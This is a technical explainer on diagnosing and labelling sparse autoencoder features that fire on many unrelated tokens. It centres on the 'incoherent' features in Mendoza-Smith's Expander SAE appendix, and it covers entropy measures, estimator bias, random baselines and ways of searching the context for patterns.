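# Incoherent sparse autoencoder features: how to diagnose, label and report features that fire on many unrelated tokens

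## What it means for a feature to be incoherent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into thousands of simpler parts, called features. They then try to give each feature a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "end of sentence", by looking at the text on which it fires. This works for many features, but others fire on a wide mix of words, symbols and word fragments. A researcher who looks for a common pattern in that mix and finds none may label the feature "incoherent".

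Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the label "incoherent" to two features of an SAE for a small language model. The label doesn't explain why the search for a common meaning failed, and most of the work with an incoherent feature is finding out why.

### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks, and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, in two steps. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. The residual-stream activation at a given layer is the vector after that layer's additions. It holds what the model has computed so far about the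 token and its context. In Pythia-70M, the open model that the two incoherent features come from, this vector has 512 coordinates.

Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time works poorly, because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. This works because only a few of those things are present at any one token.

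Bricken and colleagues also argue that redesigning the model would not make each neuron respond to a single pattern. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and sees four equally common patterns, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts correctly whenever A appears and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. So training on next-token prediction favours the neuron that fires on two patterns, even without superposition.

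An SAE leaves the model as it is and looks for the directions afterwards. Write $h$ for the activation, with $m$ coordinates, and $x$ for a much longer list of $n$ feature activations. The encoder turns $h$ into $x$, and the decoder turns $x$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$x = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

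Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives one feature a score for the current token. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, and a feature fires on a token when its score is kept. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. In Mendoza-Smith's main set-up, $m$ is 512, $n$ is 4,096 and $k$ is 64, so the SAE reconstructs every $h$ from 64 of its 4,096 features, and the average feature fires on about 1.6% of tokens. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$.

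That objective does not directly reward features that a person could name. Researchers hope that a sparse description will pick out the directions the model uses, and that these will be easier to label than neurons. Unlike next-token prediction in the toy example, squared error does not inherently reward mixing patterns together.

The hope that features would be interpretable has held up fairly well on average. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature fired. They also gave the language model Claude a written explanation of a feature and asked whether the feature makes a given token more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. These are averages, so many individual features could still make no sense.

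### What a dashboard shows

Labelling usually starts from a dashboard, a page of evidence about a single feature. The main evidence is a set of activating examples, which are snippets of text on which the feature fires, with the target token (the one where it fires) bracketed or highlighted. Bricken and colleagues' interface also shows which tokens the feature makes more or less likely to come next, and how the model's predictions change when the feature is removed. Recent dashboards have much the same form. Those in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describe neurons, list contexts at several activation strengths and the tokens promoted and suppressed. The feature page in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a histogram of activation values and a box where users can test their own text.

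Examples at lower strengths matter because the strongest examples tend to be the cleanest, and a label based only on those can make a feature seem more coherent than it is. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires strongly, but only 25% of those on which it barely fires.

The dashboards in Mendoza-Smith's appendix are less detailed. Each gives a category, the feature's highest overlap with any feature of some ordinary SAEs, a check on how steady its firing rate is, its most common target tokens and, for some features, a few sample contexts. None lists the tokens that the feature promotes. The appendix also gives no sample contexts for the two incoherent features, so readers can't look for the missing pattern in the published material.

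### Four features from one small dictionary

Each decoder direction in an Expander SAE can use only $d$ coordinates of the residual stream (here 30 out of 512), which are chosen at random and fixed before training starts, whereas in an ordinary SAE it can use all of them. The training run was also very small, at 5,000 steps over 200,000 tokens.

For comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion data points, and some runs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which Mendoza-Smith credits for the TopK design, used 6.4 billion tokens. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made features subjectively sharper. A longer run, or a decoder without the 30-coordinate limit, might well have made the two incoherent features nameable or dropped them altogether. The appendix describes only eight of the 4,096 features, so finding two incoherent ones among them does not show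 how common such features are, in this dictionary or any other.

The table compares the two with a pair of features that Mendoza-Smith could explain. Target entropy, in bits, measures how widely a feature's firing spreads over different tokens. The last column gives each feature's highest overlap with any feature in an ordinary SAE. Overlap is the share of tokens on which both features fire, out of all tokens on which at least one does.

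| Feature | Category | Target entropy | Commonest target tokens | Best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3248 | incoherent | 6.62 bits | d, newline, int, lib, "F" | 0.091 |
| 3045 | incoherent | 5.98 bits | underscore, full stop, 2 | 0.089 |
| 2967 | neuron-pattern | 1.45 bits | full stop, newline | 0.962 |
| 2909 | positional | 6.32 bits | "In", "M", #, "package", "F" | 0.929 |

Feature 2967 is coherent. It fires on full stops and line breaks, marking the ends of sentences, and an ordinary SAE has a near-identical feature. Its entropy across tokens is 1.45 bits, about what it would be if the feature fired equally often on two or three tokens.

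Feature 3248 is as spread out as a feature that fires equally on roughly a hundred tokens. Mendoza-Smith found no consistent text to the left of its targets and no dominant concept. Its firing rate is nearly the same in two halves of the data (a ratio of 0.995), which is presented in the appendix as a sign that the firing pattern is reproducible. That seems a little generous, because a steady rate means only that the feature fires equally often in both halves, which could also be true of a feature with no pattern.

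Feature 3045 fires mostly on punctuation and digits. Mendoza-Smith suggests that it might detect "code-like context" but finds its targets too scattered to settle on one concept. Two of feature 3248's targets, int and lib, could also come from source code.

Mendoza-Smith describes feature 2909 as firing at the beginnings of sentences, which makes it coherent even though its target tokens look as unrelated as those of feature 3248. Both lists even include the token "F". In the printed examples, the target repeats the opening of the passage ("Fred" for a text that starts with "Frederick"), so the feature may fire only on the first token of the passage. Either rule depends on the token's position, not its identity, so a list of tokens can't reveal it.

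### Diffuse is a measurement, incoherent is a verdict

A feature is diffuse if its target entropy is high, and incoherent if a stated set of tests found no common pattern. Feature 2909 is more diffuse than feature 3045 (6.32 bits against 5.98), yet only feature 3045 counts as incoherent, so the two terms need to be kept separate. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same data will get the same entropy, but adding a test can change whether a feature counts as incoherent.

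Mendoza-Smith calls a feature "novel" when its best overlap with the ordinary SAEs is below 0.1, which is true of both incoherent features. The median target entropy of the novel features in this dictionary is 7.97 bits. Both incoherent features fall below that, so on paper their targets are less spread out than those of a typical novel feature. The comparison is rough, because the token counts in the appendix are small and probably come from a smaller sample, which tends to lower the entropy. Even so, a wide spread of targets cannot be why these two features were labeled incoherent.

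Other measures of spread may disagree. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its top 30 tokens, alongside an entropy measure. Whether a researcher calls a feature incoherent depends on what else they tried besides measuring spread. Feature 2113 in Mendoza-Smith's appendix has targets as mixed as any (among them n, >, "don" and "a") and no stated concept, but it was not classified as incoherent because the 30 coordinates behind it are active together far more often than chance would predict.

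"Incoherent" has a different meaning in compressed sensing, which can cause confusion. In that field, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, coherence describes how closely the columns of a dictionary align with one another. An incoherent dictionary is desirable because its columns are easy to tell apart. Mendoza-Smith uses "cumulative coherence" in this sense in the proofs, but in the same paper has language models rate dashboards for "coherence" in the everyday sense.

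The other meaning comes from a 2024 forum post, *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, which calls a whole SAE incoherent if it allows two equally good explanations of one activation. Suppose a dictionary contains directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3 = f_2 - \alpha f_1$. The activation $f_1 + f_2$ also equals $(1+\alpha)f_1 + f_3$. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, but their labels may have little in common. An SAE can be incoherent in this sense even if each of its features has a clear label.

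### Three explanations for a feature with no label

A feature may seem incoherent because the tools missed its pattern. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fired on some strings in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but not on others, with no obvious rule. The clue was ICAgICAg, a token strongly associated with the feature, which decodes to six spaces. The feature appears to fire on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, which a list of target tokens would not reveal. Automated labels can miss patterns too. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features with poor automated interpretability scores that nonetheless fired reliably on new text written to trigger them, and most of the eight looked interpretable on inspection. This is a small sample, but it shows that a low score can result from a labelling failure.

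The feature may also reflect a real computation that has no simple description in words. Later layers use what is in the residual stream whether or not English has a name for it. Some features are easier to understand from their effects than from their inputs. Bricken and colleagues describe one that fires mostly on "the" in mathematical prose but also on "special" and "this". A noun phrase tends to follow each of these tokens, which explains an otherwise odd set. A feature with a messier effect on the output might not have such a tidy description. From the outside, though, a feature with no simple description looks the same as one whose pattern nobody has found yet, and no number of failed labels can prove that a description does not exist.

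Last, the feature may be an artefact of the autoencoder. One possible cause is the TopK rule, which uses the same number of features whatever the input, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out. Even on a token with little to describe, 64 features must fire, and the surplus ones could end up with an arbitrary mix of targets. Another possible cause is the autoencoder's size. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an SAE too narrow to give two correlated features a unit each will mix part of one into the unit for the other. Chance also plays a part, because separate training runs learn different features, as Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*.

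Features that come and go between runs aren't necessarily diffuse, though. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), both stable and unstable features fall into two main groups by entropy. The unstable ones don't sound much like feature 3248, since their labels tend to describe narrow surface triggers such as a substring or a punctuation mark.

These explanations imply different test results. If the tools missed a pattern, a better search should produce a description that predicts where the feature fires on fresh text. If the feature belongs to a computation that has no name, descriptions will keep failing, but removing the feature should change the model's predictions in some regular way, and the feature should reappear in SAEs trained from other random seeds. An artefact is more likely to disappear on retraining, or to resemble features in an SAE trained on a model with random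 weights. These tests are not conclusive, because a unit that mixes two real features will still affect the output, and a single feature can follow a clear rule when it fires strongly but fire on almost anything when it fires weakly.

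## Measuring how widely a feature fires

Target entropy puts a number on how mixed a feature's target tokens are. To measure it, a researcher runs the language model and the SAE over a body of text, collects every token on which the feature fires, and works out the share $p(t)$ of those firings that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

Suppose half of a feature's firings are on full stops, a quarter are on line breaks, and an eighth each are on "?" and "!". The full stop contributes ½ × 1 bit, the line break ¼ × 2 bits, and the other two ⅛ × 3 bits each, so the entropy is 1.75 bits. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero.

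Entropy in bits is easier to picture when converted into an effective number of tokens, $2^H$, which is how many equally common tokens would produce the same entropy. In the example it is 3.4, a little under four because the four tokens are not equally common. For Mendoza-Smith's features, 6.62 bits (feature 3248) is about 98 tokens, 5.98 bits (3045) about 63, 6.32 bits (2909) about 80, and 1.45 bits (2967) about 2.7. The effective number grows exponentially with entropy, so the gap of 0.64 bits between the two incoherent features means that 3248 has about 56% more effective tokens than 3045.

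Very different features can have the same entropy. A feature that fires equally often on 63 tokens has an entropy of 5.98 bits, and so does one with half its firings on a single token and the rest spread evenly over a thousand others. The second is much closer to a single-token detector. The share of firings on the most common token separates the two easily (1.6% against 50%). The share on the top 30 tokens, used in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, barely separates them (48% against 51%), but it is better at picking out features that depend on a short list of words. In that paper, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features had a top-30 share above one half, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

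Papers also differ in what they count. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts every firing equally and uses natural logarithms, so its results are in nats rather than bits (6.62 bits is 4.59 nats). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) weights each token by its total activation and uses only the examples on which the feature fires most strongly. The choice can change the result substantially. Suppose a feature fires 100 times on one token with strength 10, and once each on 100 other tokens with strength 1. Counting firings gives 4.3 bits, or 20 effective tokens, while weighting by activation gives 1.0 bits, or about two. Both figures are valid, but a feature that follows a clear rule when it fires strongly and also fires weakly on many unrelated tokens will look diffuse by the first method and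 narrow by the second.

### Rare features look narrower than they are

With $N$ firings, the measured entropy can't exceed $\log_2 N$, because at most $N$ different tokens can appear. A feature that fires 50 times can't score above 5.64 bits, even if it never fires on the same token twice. So Feature 3248 must have fired at least 99 times in the sample that gave its entropy of 6.62 bits.

The estimate is also too low on average well before it reaches that ceiling. A small sample misses many of the rarer tokens, and this makes the distribution look more concentrated than it is. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that the plain formula underestimates on average, and derive the size of the error to a first approximation. Adding it back gives the Miller–Madow correction, which in bits is

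$$H_{\mathrm{MM}} = H + \frac{K-1}{2N\ln 2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of different tokens on which the feature could fire, which is unknown for an SAE feature. Setting $K$ to a vocabulary size of 50,000 would add 180 bits to the estimate for a feature with 200 firings. This correction is absurdly large because the approximation only works when $N$ is large compared with $K$. The usual compromise is to set $K$ to the number of distinct tokens in the sample, which corrects only part of the error.

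Suppose a feature fires 200 times, once on each of 80 tokens and three times on each of 40 others. The plain entropy formula gives 6.69 bits, or 103 effective tokens. With $K$ = 120, the Miller–Madow correction adds 0.43 bits, which raises the effective number to 139.

The Chao–Shen estimator makes better use of the tokens that appear only once. These account for 80 of the 200 firings, which gives an estimate that about 40% of further firings would land on tokens not yet seen. The estimator scales down the observed shares to leave room for those tokens, then gives extra weight to the rare ones to account for similar tokens that the sample missed. For the same feature, it gives 7.38 bits, or about 166 effective tokens. The three methods' estimates of the effective number of tokens therefore differ by 60%, even though they use the same counts.

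Arora and colleagues compared several estimators on word frequencies from five languages, with samples of 100 to 100,000 words. Horvitz–Thompson, a relative of Chao–Shen, was usually best below about 2,000 words, but on larger samples its estimates were too high and eventually worse than those of the uncorrected formula. Every other correction beat the uncorrected formula at every sample size. On larger samples, a Bayesian method by Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek was usually best, with Chao–Shen close behind. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) favours a later estimator by Chao, Wang and Jost, on the grounds that it is less biased than Chao–Shen and converges faster.

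For SAE features, this bias is probably a more serious problem when features are compared. Two features with the same true spread will get different entropy estimates if one fires ten times as often as the other. When Arora and colleagues repeated an earlier study of the link between nouns and the adjectives that modify them, changing the estimator cut the measured association for Italian from 20% to 11%. Drawing the same number of firings from each feature before comparing them makes the bias more nearly equal, but does not remove it.

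### What random positions would give

Whether an entropy of 6.62 bits is high depends on the text. Mendoza-Smith puts the entropy of all tokens in the Pile, the text used in the experiments, in the "low double digits", and infers that features at around 8 bits fire on a broad set of tokens. But the entropy of the whole text is the wrong comparison for a feature that has fired a few hundred times, because even a feature that fired at random would score far below it.

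A rough calculation shows by how much. It assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in which a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law, a fair approximation for English words). The true entropy of this distribution is 10.9 bits. Applying the plain formula to randomly picked positions gives the following estimates.

| Positions drawn | Ceiling, log₂ N | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|
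| 200 | 7.6 bits | 6.8 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 8.2 bits |
| 4,000 | 12.0 bits | 9.2 bits |

If feature 3248 fired about 200 times, an entropy of 6.62 bits would be only slightly below what random positions produce, so its targets would be nearly as mixed as ordinary text. If it fired 1,000 times, the same entropy would mean it is clearly selective. The appendix doesn't give how many times the feature fired, so we can't tell from the published entropy alone whether it is selective.

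Real token frequencies depart from Zipf's law, especially among the most common tokens, so the table is only a guide. Computing the real baseline for a feature with $N$ firings takes little compute. It involves drawing $N$ random positions from the same text, computing the entropy of their tokens, and repeating this many times to get a range. A feature whose entropy is well below that range fires disproportionately on some tokens. A feature within the range may still follow a rule, but not one about which token is present.

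The size of the gap is harder to interpret because it depends on the sample size. If a feature fires evenly on 250 distinct tokens, its entropy stays close to 8 bits whether it fires 1,000 or 4,000 times, while the random baseline rises by a full bit, so the feature would seem more selective in the larger sample.

### Position, preceding token and neurons

Token entropy can't detect whether a feature's firing depends on its position in the passage or on the preceding text, so Mendoza-Smith combines target entropy with three other measures.

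Position entropy applies the entropy formula to the positions where a feature fires. The experiments used passages of 128 tokens, so a feature that fires equally often at every position has a position entropy of 7 bits, and one that fires only on the first token has zero. Because there are only 128 possible positions, small samples distort position entropy less than token entropy. With 200 firings, the estimate for an evenly spread feature would still be about half a bit too low.

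Another measure is the entropy of the token just before the target. Mendoza-Smith tentatively describes feature 1587 as firing on the content word after "of". The most common tokens before its targets are "of", "some" and "one", in that order. Phrases such as "some of the" may make this result harder to interpret, since the feature's most common targets are "of" and "the". The measure detects only the simplest contextual rules and would stay high for a rule that depends on a word five tokens earlier.

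The last measure uses the activation vector instead of the text. It tests whether the 30 coordinates that a feature can use, which Mendoza-Smith calls its underlying neurons, are active together more often than expected by chance. If they are, that is evidence of structure inside the model, but it doesn't directly show whether a person could name the pattern. The measure also doesn't transfer well to ordinary SAEs, where every feature can use all 512 coordinates.

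Mendoza-Smith uses these four quantities to classify each feature as "neuron-pattern", "positional", "other" or "incoherent". The appendix doesn't give numerical thresholds or the order of the rules, but the printed examples show roughly how the rules work.

| Category | Evidence in the printed examples | Features |
|---|---|---|
| neuron-pattern | underlying coordinates active together (stated for 2113) | 2113, 1834, 2967, 1500 |
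| positional | low position entropy | 2909 |
| other | a plausible grammatical reading, but neither label above | 1587 |
| incoherent | no consistent context or dominant concept | 3248, 3045 |

A feature is labeled "incoherent" when it meets none of the other rules, so the label's meaning depends on which rules came before it. Without the position entropy rule, feature 2909, which marks the starts of passages, might well have been labeled incoherent. Its most common target, "In", accounts for only 11 firings, and of the four quantities used to assign categories, low position entropy is the only one given in the appendix that distinguishes it from the two incoherent features. It also has a close match in an ordinary SAE, but the categories don't take overlap into account.

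Mendoza-Smith suspects that feature 3045 detects code-like text. The four measures can't confirm this because none of them accounts for the kind of document a token comes from. Adding the entropy of the document's source as a fifth measure might put the feature in a category of its own.

### Does high entropy mark a bad feature?

Mendoza-Smith plots median target entropy as a "monosemanticity proxy", on the idea that a feature with one meaning should fire on fewer kinds of token. The paper also compares novel features (best overlap with the ordinary SAEs below 0.1) with shared ones (above 0.5), which provides a test of that idea. If a match in an ordinary SAE indicates a sound feature and high entropy indicates a bad one, the shared features should have clearly lower entropy. The table gives medians over 128,000 held-out tokens, where $d$ is the number of coordinates each feature can use.

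| d | Novel: entropy | Shared: entropy | Shared: firing rate | Number shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.90 bits | 7.72 bits | 2.51% | 22 |
| 30 | 7.97 bits | 7.90 bits | 3.18% | 20 |
| 50 | 7.87 bits | 10.31 bits | 32.51% | 20 |
| 100 | 7.90 bits | 7.06 bits | 3.15% | 34 |
| 200 | 7.77 bits | 6.78 bits | 2.82% | 57 |

At $d$ = 30, the setting used for the dashboards, the two groups are almost tied, at roughly 251 and 239 effective tokens. At $d$ = 50, the shared features are much more diffuse than the novel ones because the median shared feature fires on a third of all tokens. The targets of such dense features are bound to resemble the text as a whole. The shared features are much narrower than the novel ones only at $d$ = 100 and 200.

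Mendoza-Smith attributes the variation between rows to the small size of the shared groups. At $d$ = 30, the median novel feature fires on 0.96% of tokens, or about 1,230 times in the sample, while the median shared feature fires about 4,070 times. Sampling equal numbers of firings would lower the shared features' entropies somewhat and widen the gap between the two groups. Entropy may carry a weak signal about whether a feature has a match, but these results don't justify discarding a feature for being diffuse.

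The median novel feature has a token entropy of 7.97 bits. Under the Zipf approximation, 1,230 random positions would have about 8.4 bits, so the typical novel feature is not far from random when judged by its tokens alone. Thousands of features in this dictionary are novel, so either most of them are incoherent or token entropy is a poor test of coherence.

The lower entropies of the two incoherent features are inconclusive, because the dashboards probably come from a much smaller sample than the table. The evidence for this is feature 2967, whose top targets are the full stop, with 110 firings, and the line break, with 78. If those are its two most common tokens, an entropy of 1.45 bits allows only about 12 to 37 other firings, for a total of 200 to 225. Over 128,000 tokens, that would be a rate of less than 0.2%, which is hard to believe for a feature that marks full stops and line breaks.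 At the median rate for shared features, 225 firings would take only about 7,000 tokens.

On a sample that small, the median novel feature would fire about 67 times and could not score above 6.1 bits. Feature 3248 would then be more diffuse than the typical novel feature, although the raw numbers make it look less diffuse. The comparison between features 2909 and 3045 is more reliable because both figures come from the dashboards.

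Other evidence also counts against a simple link between entropy and coherence. Mendoza-Smith had two language models rate feature dashboards for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, using 25 features per SAE. The average was 3.72 for the Expander SAE with $d$ = 200 and 2.83 for the one with $d$ = 7, but the median entropy of their novel features differed by only 0.13 bits. The comparison is imperfect because the rated features were not all novel.

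Heap and colleagues print dashboards for individual features of a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. Each gives the feature's entropy and a score for how well a language model, given only the feature's label, can tell correctly marked target tokens from wrongly marked ones. Guessing would score 0.5. A feature that fires on pieces of surnames, such as "Dun" in "Dunham", has an entropy of 0.639 on their scale and scores 0.900. Another, which fires on opening quotation marks, has a much lower entropy of 0.097 but scores 0.797, so the more diffuse feature was easier to predict.

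Entropy also rises with depth in the trained models that Heap and colleagues studied. They expected this because features in later layers should depend less on the current token and more on what the text is about. If so, high entropy is partly a sign of abstraction. The high-entropy group in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also includes concepts that many different words can express.

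Token statistics don't reveal what some features do. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features aligned with directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. These features are hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on, but some have a much larger effect than randomly chosen features on how spread out the model's predictions are.

### Grouping tokens by meaning

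The formula for $H$ uses only how often each token appears, not what the tokens are. A feature that fires equally often on forty verbs of motion ("walk", "run", "climb" and so on) has an entropy of 5.32 bits. A feature that fires equally often on forty randomly chosen tokens has the same entropy, even though only the verb feature deserves a short label.

Some of the spread comes only from differences in capitalisation and spacing. Tokenisers usually treat "walk", "Walk" and the same two strings with a leading space as four different tokens. If all four are equally common, they add 2 bits to the entropy of a feature that responds to a single word. Merging such variants before counting takes almost no work.

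A further step is to sort tokens into clusters of similar meaning and compute the entropy over clusters. If each token belongs to one cluster, the total splits exactly:

$$H(\text{token}) = H(\text{cluster}) + H(\text{token} \mid \text{cluster})$$

The second term is the average spread within a cluster. If the clustering puts all forty verbs together, the entropy between clusters is zero and all 5.32 bits are within the cluster. For the forty unrelated tokens, nearly all of the entropy would be between clusters. A feature that fires on the verbs half of the time and on line breaks the other half has a total entropy of 3.66 bits, with 1 bit between clusters and 2.66 within them. The 1 bit is a hint that the feature is polysemantic, with two separate patterns that each have a simple label.

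The cluster entropy depends on how the tokens are grouped. Putting all tokens in one cluster makes every feature look perfectly coherent, while giving each token its own cluster returns the original entropy. The random-position baseline helps here too, because it shows how low the cluster entropy would be for a feature with no preference. Many tokens have no meaning to group by, which is a harder problem. Feature 3248's targets include d, int and "F", and even int could be a type name in a program or the start of an ordinary word.

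Clustering the contexts avoids this problem. A separate language model can turn the text around each firing into a vector, an algorithm can group the vectors, and the entropy over those groups measures how many kinds of context the feature fires in. If feature 3045 does detect code, its contexts should fall into a few groups even though its targets are scattered. The vectors should not come from the layer the SAE reads. A feature fires when that layer's activation points in a certain direction, so the activations where it fires are already somewhat alike, and even a meaningless feature could seem to have a theme.

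## Searching the context for a pattern the tokens do not show

A feature whose target tokens look random may still follow a rule about the text around them. A reader has to find that rule from examples, and the choice of examples limits which rules they can find. For the coherence ratings of Expander SAEs, Mendoza-Smith showed two language models the 15 contexts where each feature fired most strongly, in windows of 16 tokens. This is a quick way to compare SAEs, but a reader with only those examples couldn't spot a rule that depends on the page's topic, or notice that the feature does something different when it fires weakly.

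For a fuller search, a researcher first displays more text around each example. They then add examples that activate the feature more weakly, sort the examples into groups and look for similar texts on which the feature does not fire.

### Reading more of the text

Models such as Pythia process text from left to right, so only the target token and the text before it can make a feature fire. The text after the target may only be a clue to what the model was predicting. A wider window should therefore extend mainly to the left, ideally to the start of the passage. The earlier text can reveal that the feature depends on a topic, an unclosed bracket or a name that appeared forty tokens before the target.

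Short windows often cut out context that a feature needs to fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shortened each example to the target and ten tokens on either side, then checked whether the feature still fired. It excluded any feature that failed to fire on more than a tenth of its shortened examples. In GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, this removed 51% of the features tested in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million.

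Some features need far more text than that. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens. 15% of its features never fired in 256-token passages, compared with 5% in 1,024-token passages. Their labelling system used 32-token examples, and they expected it to miss features that depend on longer contexts.

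A simple way to find out how much context a feature needs is to delete text from the left, a few tokens at a time, until the feature stops firing. A feature that needs only three tokens of context follows a local rule, while one that needs sixty probably responds to the topic or the kind of document. Deleting text also moves the target token closer to the start of the passage, which can change the activation. Repeating the test with unrelated text of the same length in place of the deleted part controls for this shift.

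A wide window makes coincidental patterns more likely. Almost any 128-token passage has a topic, and fifteen such passages will usually have a few words or themes in common.

### Weak firings as well as strong ones

As with the Arabic feature, weak firings are often more mixed than strong ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* shows a feature that fires most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on examples that include sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature, apparently for spaceflight, fires weakly on "shuttle" in a text that isn't about space and on "enterprise" where it means the aircraft carrier.

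Feature 1834 in the Expander dictionary may be similar. Mendoza-Smith suggests that it detects contractions such as "doesn't", and all four printed contexts fit that explanation. But of its five most common targets, "don" and "doesn" account for 46 firings, while a comma, a dash and "number", which the explanation doesn't cover, account for 45. The appendix doesn't report how strongly the feature fired on either group.

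A well-known warning about relying on strong examples predates SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, by looking at the ten sentences in a dataset that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from online novels described people taking objects out of a pocket or briefcase. Each theme would have made a convincing label if the researchers had used only one dataset. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

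Random directions in BERT's activation space looked as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators searched for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held the ten that activated most strongly or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random draws. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this result to the geometry of the space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with a shared theme.

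The result doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, because an SAE feature fires on single tokens and is inactive on most text. But SAE features show a related instability. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored language-model descriptions of features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and repeated the process with different random draws of examples. One score, purity, measures how exclusive a feature's high activations are to the described concept. They estimated that almost none of the variation in purity came from lasting differences between features in either model, so a feature that looked pure on one draw was no more likely than any other to look pure on the next.

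Scores also changed with the choice of text. This needn't be an error, since a feature for source code ought to look different on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar collections of general web text. The two may be less alike than they assume, because the Pile also contains a good deal of code and scientific writing. The descriptions stayed similar even when their scores varied, so similar labels from two samples are weak evidence that the label is right.

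One remedy is to sort a feature's firings by strength, split them into ten equal groups and take a few examples from each. Paulo and colleagues compared this with using only the strongest examples. Labels based on the strongest examples were concise and specific but matched weaker firings less well. Labels based on the whole range covered more of the firings but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

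For a diffuse feature, the bigger risk is probably a label that is too broad, because one that has to cover forty unrelated examples can end up as "various words and punctuation". Describing each strength band separately and checking where the description stops fitting is safer. If a theme holds only for the strongest tenth of firings, the label should state that limit.

### Sorting the examples

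Once the sample covers the full range of strengths, the examples can be sorted by something other than their target token. Sorting by the preceding token can expose local grammar, and sorting by position shows whether a feature marks the start of a passage, as feature 2909 does. Sorting by document type can reveal a feature for code or legal text. Sorting by language helps when the targets look unrelated but are translations of one another, such as "dog", "Hund" and "perro". Automated labels can miss such patterns, and *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has separate categories for "missed syntax" and "missed context".

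Raw counts of preceding tokens can mislead. "The" is the most common token before feature 1834's targets, with 35 firings, but it is so common in English that it would rank near the top for many features that follow no rule. A more useful figure is the firing rate after "the" divided by the feature's overall firing rate. If that ratio is close to 1, the feature fires about as often after "the" as it does elsewhere, and the 35 firings are not evidence of a pattern.

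Sorting also produces false positives. A researcher who compares firing rates after 200 different tokens, and accepts any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, should expect about ten to pass by luck. Firings within a document aren't independent, and one long JavaScript file could supply most of the examples. Taking only one or two examples from each document largely prevents a single file from dominating the sample.

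Even a real pattern may be too general to identify the feature. Three of the four contexts that Mendoza-Smith prints for feature 2113 look like code or structured data. If feature 3045 also fires in code, as Mendoza-Smith suspects, the label "fires in code" would not distinguish the two features.

### Texts on which the feature stays silent

Examples of a feature firing don't show how broad its rule is. If all the examples come from recipes, the feature could be responding to recipes, instructions or food. Similar texts where the feature doesn't fire narrow this down.

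The easiest near-misses to find are other occurrences of the same token. If a feature fires on some full stops but not others, the token alone cannot explain the firing. Comparing tokens in the same document where the feature does and does not fire holds the topic constant. A researcher can also edit an example one detail at a time, such as changing "flour" to "cement" in a recipe, and see which edits stop the feature from firing. Random text is much less informative, because almost any description that mentions food will separate recipes from random web pages.

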